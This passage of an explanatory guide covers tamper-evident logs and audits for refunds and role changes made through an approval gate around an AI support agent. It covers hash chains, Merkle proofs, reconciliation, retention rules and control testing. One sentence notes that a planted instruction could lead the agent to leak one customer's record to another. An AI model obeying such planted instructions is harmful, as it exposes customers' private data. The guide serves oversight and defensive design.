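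If the gate signs each entry with a key that the employee doesn't have, he can't produce a valid entry for $400. But he can still delete the latest entries, because the signatures on the remaining ones are genuine. Someone who steals the gate's key can also sign false entries. The gate can limit the damage by changing its key every hour and destroying the old one, so that a thief can't forge signatures for earlier hours. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, discuss this kind of protection, called forward integrity, which assumes that the log's owner is honest until an attacker takes over. They consider it more realistic to assume that the owner may be dishonest from the start.

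Protection against a dishonest owner has to come from outside. With outside anchoring, the vendor regularly sends the latest digest and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control, such as its accountant. If the accountant has noted "three entries, 698", a rebuilt log ending in 328 won't match, and neither will a log shortened to two entries. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) stated the general principle that to show a document existed before a certain moment, one has to use it to cause an event that others can observe.

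| Protection | One entry altered | Whole chain rebuilt | End cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Chain with signatures | Detected | Detected, unless the gate's key is compromised | Not detected |
| Chain with outside anchoring | Detected | Detected for anchored entries | Detected for anchored entries |
| Write-once storage | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

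With hourly anchors, someone could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries. An anchor also can't show that the gate wrote an entry when the change happened. Haber and Stornetta point out that if time can pass between creating and stamping a document, the stamp proves only that nobody has back-dated it. They suggest making the stamp part of the event, for example in a sequence of stock trades. The gate can do something similar by holding each change until it has written the entry.

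Write-once storage accepts new data but prevents anyone from changing or erasing it for a set period. The last row of the table holds only if the storage works as intended and nobody can switch off the protection. Crosby and Wallach note in their slides that the security of such devices depends on correct operation. An administrator who can shorten the retention period or close the storage account may be able to defeat the protection.

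A hash chain can show that someone altered entry 2, but it can't restore the original figure of $310. A second copy preserves that figure, so the vendor should keep one under somebody else's control, whichever method it uses.

Somebody also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody audits isn't tamper-evident, and that an owner who knows which entries won't be audited can alter those. The vendor's log is small enough for a program run by internal audit to recalculate the whole chain every night.

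### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Martin's company may also want to check that the log contains his approval, but the vendor can't show it other customers' refunds. A Merkle tree solves this problem by combining digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries.

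```
                  root
               /        \
             k            l
           /   \        /   \
          g     h      i     j
         / \   / \    / \    |
        a   b c   d  e   f   |
        |   | |   |  |   |   |
Entry   1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

Suppose Martin's approval is entry 4, and his company already has the root. The vendor sends the entry and three digests, c, g and l. The company then makes four calculations:

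1. It computes d from entry 4.
2. It combines c and d to get h.
3. It combines g and h to get k.
4. It combines k and l to get the root.

If the result matches the root the company already had, entry 4 is in the log exactly as the vendor sent it, because any change to the entry would have changed d, and therefore h, k and the root. The company sees three digests but no readable content from the other six entries.

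The tree can also be used to prove that entries have only been added to a log, not changed or removed. When the log had four entries, its root was k. Someone who kept k needs only l to calculate the new root and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. If the owner had removed entry 4 and continued with different entries, he couldn't supply a digest that combines with k to give the new root.

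These proofs stay short as the log grows. Proving that an entry is in a log of 1,500 takes at most 11 digests. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes for such a proof, while a hash chain could require 800 megabytes. The vendor's own auditor can read the whole log and gains little from short proofs, so a plain hash chain is enough until outsiders need to check single entries.

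A dishonest owner could still keep two logs and choose which one to show each customer. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't prevent this and say that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors exchange the roots they receive, or that the owner publish each root where everyone can see it.

In Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, a log also returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. If the certificate is later missing from the log, the timestamp is evidence against the log. The vendor could similarly give Martin a signed receipt as soon as he approves. Dropping his entry would then be risky, because he could prove that the vendor had accepted it.

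### Changes missing from the log

All these methods protect entries only after the gate has written them, so they can't prove that the gate recorded every change or that an entry was true when written. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client can put garbage into their log, which will then preserve it. A log also can't prove that Martin understood the request, since his signature shows only that his phone signed the challenge.

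The vendor can find missing and false log entries by comparing the log with the systems where the changes took effect. For refunds, it matches log entries to the payment provider's list by idempotency key. Suppose the two lists for one day look like this.

| Invoice | Log | Payment provider | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2093 | $310 | $310 | The records match |
| 2101 | $150 | $150 | The records match |
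| 2117 | None | $90 | Someone bypassed the gate, or the gate failed to record the refund |
| 2120 | $90 | None | The refund hasn't arrived, or the entry is false |
| Total | $550 | $550 | |

The totals agree even though two of the four refunds are wrong, so the vendor also has to compare each refund's amount and payee and look for two payments under one entry. A refund sent just before midnight may appear on the provider's list the next day, so the vendor should keep a missing payment open for a day or two before treating it as an error.

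For roles, the vendor can calculate who should be an administrator:

expected administrators = administrators at the last check + roles granted − roles removed

Anyone who has the role in the identity system but isn't on the expected list got it some other way. But this comparison misses someone who became an administrator at 2 a.m. and gave up the role at 3 a.m. The vendor should therefore also match each change in the identity system's own history to the log, including changes to groups, since a new group can bring a role with it, as it did for Dana.

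The person or program making the comparison should get the lists directly from the payment provider and the identity system, with a read-only credential. If the billing team supplies its own export, someone who made an improper refund could leave it out. An unmatched change may have a legitimate explanation, such as an employee using the provider's website during an outage. The vendor should record the explanation and have someone other than that employee approve it.

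### Who may read and delete

The log contains customers' messages and payment details, and it shows which refunds went through without review. Support employees need access only to the cases they are working on, while internal audit needs access to everything. The AI support agent should have no general access, because a planted instruction could lead it to repeat one customer's record to another. If it needs to know about an earlier refusal, the gate can supply that one fact. The log keeper should record who reads entries, particularly when someone reads many at once.

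Only the log keeper should be able to delete entries, and only those past their retention date. Two people should approve any exception. The log keeper has to suspend deletion of any records involved in a lawsuit or an investigation.

Different parts of the record need different retention periods. The vendor might delete chat text after a year but keep the approval and the result for six years. For a role change, the six years should start when the role ends. If they started when the role began, the vendor could delete the record while the role was still active, and nobody could then explain why that person had been made an administrator.

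### The American rules for brokers

Some financial firms have less choice about how long they keep records. They are subject to Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. The rule applies to exchange members and certain other brokers and dealers, according to *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule doesn't cover the software vendor in the example. The 2012 edition of the Code required firms to keep some records for six years and others for three, with the first two years in an easily accessible place. A firm should check these periods against the current text.

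Brokers that kept electronic records formerly had to use write-once storage for them. As FINRA (2022) explains in its comparison of the old and new rules, they can now choose a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide by the agency's staff, says firms have had to comply with the amended rule since 3 May 2023. The audit trail must include:

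- every modification or deletion of a record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- where applicable, the identity of the individual who did so
- any other information needed to keep the record authentic and reliable and to re-create the original

A hash chain alone doesn't meet this standard, because it would reveal that someone had changed the $310 but wouldn't show the original amount, which the firm must be able to do. The guide doesn't mention hash chains, so a system that keeps every earlier version can qualify without one. The guide refers to an individual and doesn't mention AI agents. If an agent makes a change, a firm would be prudent to record both the agent and the person who directs it.

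The rule also requires an executive officer or an outside party to promise in writing to give regulators the records. An officer who makes this promise needs access to the system, either directly or through a specialist, and may name up to two employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help. If the regulator asks, the firm must supply the record and its audit trail in a reasonably usable electronic format. Any company can adopt this requirement to avoid having a log that only one engineer can export, which would be of little use.

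Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the SEC plans to propose changes to the part of Rule 17a-4 about business communications, and Sidley expects the proposal to narrow what brokers have to keep. Since 2022, the SEC and FINRA have imposed more than $1.1 billion in penalties on firms that failed to preserve business messages sent outside approved channels. An approval given in a private messaging app could create the same problem. Corso's *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (2026) reported on 30 November that a proposal to ease record rules for investment advisers might come soon, but that proposal does not concern Rule 17a-4.

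### Erasing a customer from a permanent log

By contrast, Article 17 of the EU's GDPR lets a person demand that a company erase her data, for instance when the company no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, including for data a company needs for legal claims or must keep under EU or member state law. An American rule such as 17a-4 doesn't count as such a law, so a broker with European customers needs another justification for keeping their records.

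If the customer's name and message are part of a hash chain, deleting them breaks the chain. The vendor can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate store and putting only its digest in the log. Haber and Stornetta used digests for a similar reason, so that their time-stamping service never received the documents. When the vendor deletes the customer's data, the chain still passes every check because the digest stays in the log.

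Someone could work out the data behind a plain digest by guessing. With 100,000 possible user numbers, a computer can calculate every digest and find the match in less than a second. The gate should therefore add a long random number to the data before computing the digest, keep this number with the data, and delete both together, including from backups. Even then, the remaining entry may count as personal data if it contains an invoice number that can be traced to the customer through the billing system.

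After the deletion, nobody can check what the customer wrote. The vendor should decide beforehand which facts it has to keep and can justify keeping, such as the amount, the rule and the result. It should also log who erased the data and on what grounds, because an unexplained gap looks like tampering.

Deleting whole entries is harder, but Crosby and Wallach describe a tree data structure that lets the owner remove old entries under an agreed rule, such as a retention date, and prove that no others have been removed. Nobody can erase a customer's message early from write-once storage, so the vendor can store the digests there and keep the messages elsewhere.

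### An auditor's test

An auditor should begin by taking a random sample of refunds from the payment provider's list and looking for the request, decision and approval behind each one. She should then take a second sample from the log and check that each recorded refund reached the right card in the right amount. She needs the first sample because a refund that bypassed the log can't appear in the second. She should run both checks on role changes too, using the identity system's history.

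If a share *p* of all changes is defective, the probability that 300 random cases contain no defect is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If the auditor finds no defects in 300 cases, the 95% upper bound on the defect rate is about 1%. This bound is approximately three divided by the number of cases. If she splits the 300 cases equally between the two directions, the bound for each is about 2%, so she needs 300 cases in each direction to get a 1% bound for both.

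At 1,500 reviewed requests a month, a 1% bound would still allow about 180 defective requests a year. Random samples are also poor at finding rare fraud. If ten of the year's 18,000 requests were fraudulent, a sample of 300 would have only about a 15% chance of including any of them. A program should therefore check every entry for valid signatures, matching digests and matching payments, and the auditor should read every new administrator role and every unusually large refund. The auditor should sample the remaining requests, because a person has to judge whether the evidence supports each decision.

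Records of ordinary changes don't show what would happen if someone tried an improper one, so the auditor also needs to test the controls. She should do this with the company's permission and on test accounts where no real money moves.

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| An employee directs the agent to propose a $400 refund and tries to approve it herself | The gate rejects her approval |
| A reviewer approves a $400 refund, and the auditor submits it as $401 | The digests don't match, and no money moves |
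| A reviewer approves a refund and withdraws the approval before execution | The executor makes no change |
| The auditor submits a completed refund again | The customer receives no second payment |
| The approval service is offline when a change is due | The change waits or expires |
| The auditor alters one entry in a copy of the log and cuts ten entries off the end of another copy | The checking program reports both |

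Erik P lists further tests, such as using one agent's token with another agent or changing an agent's configuration after its approval. In every test of the gate or the executor, the log should also contain the attempt and the reason for the refusal. The auditor should also include a few legitimate refunds, for the same reason as in the tests of reviewers.

One attempt per test is usually enough when the control is ordinary code, as long as the auditor repeats it for each kind of change and each route to the executor. But she should test withdrawal at several points between approval and execution, because the result can depend on timing. The company should rerun the tests whenever it changes the gate.

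A failed test requires a repair, even if the samples were clean. One defect in a sample of 300 raises the upper bound on the defect rate to about 1.6%, but the auditor should find the cause before relying on that figure. If a reviewer overlooked a date, the figure may be a fair estimate. But if one employee's refunds never reached the log, the auditor should check all of that employee's refunds.
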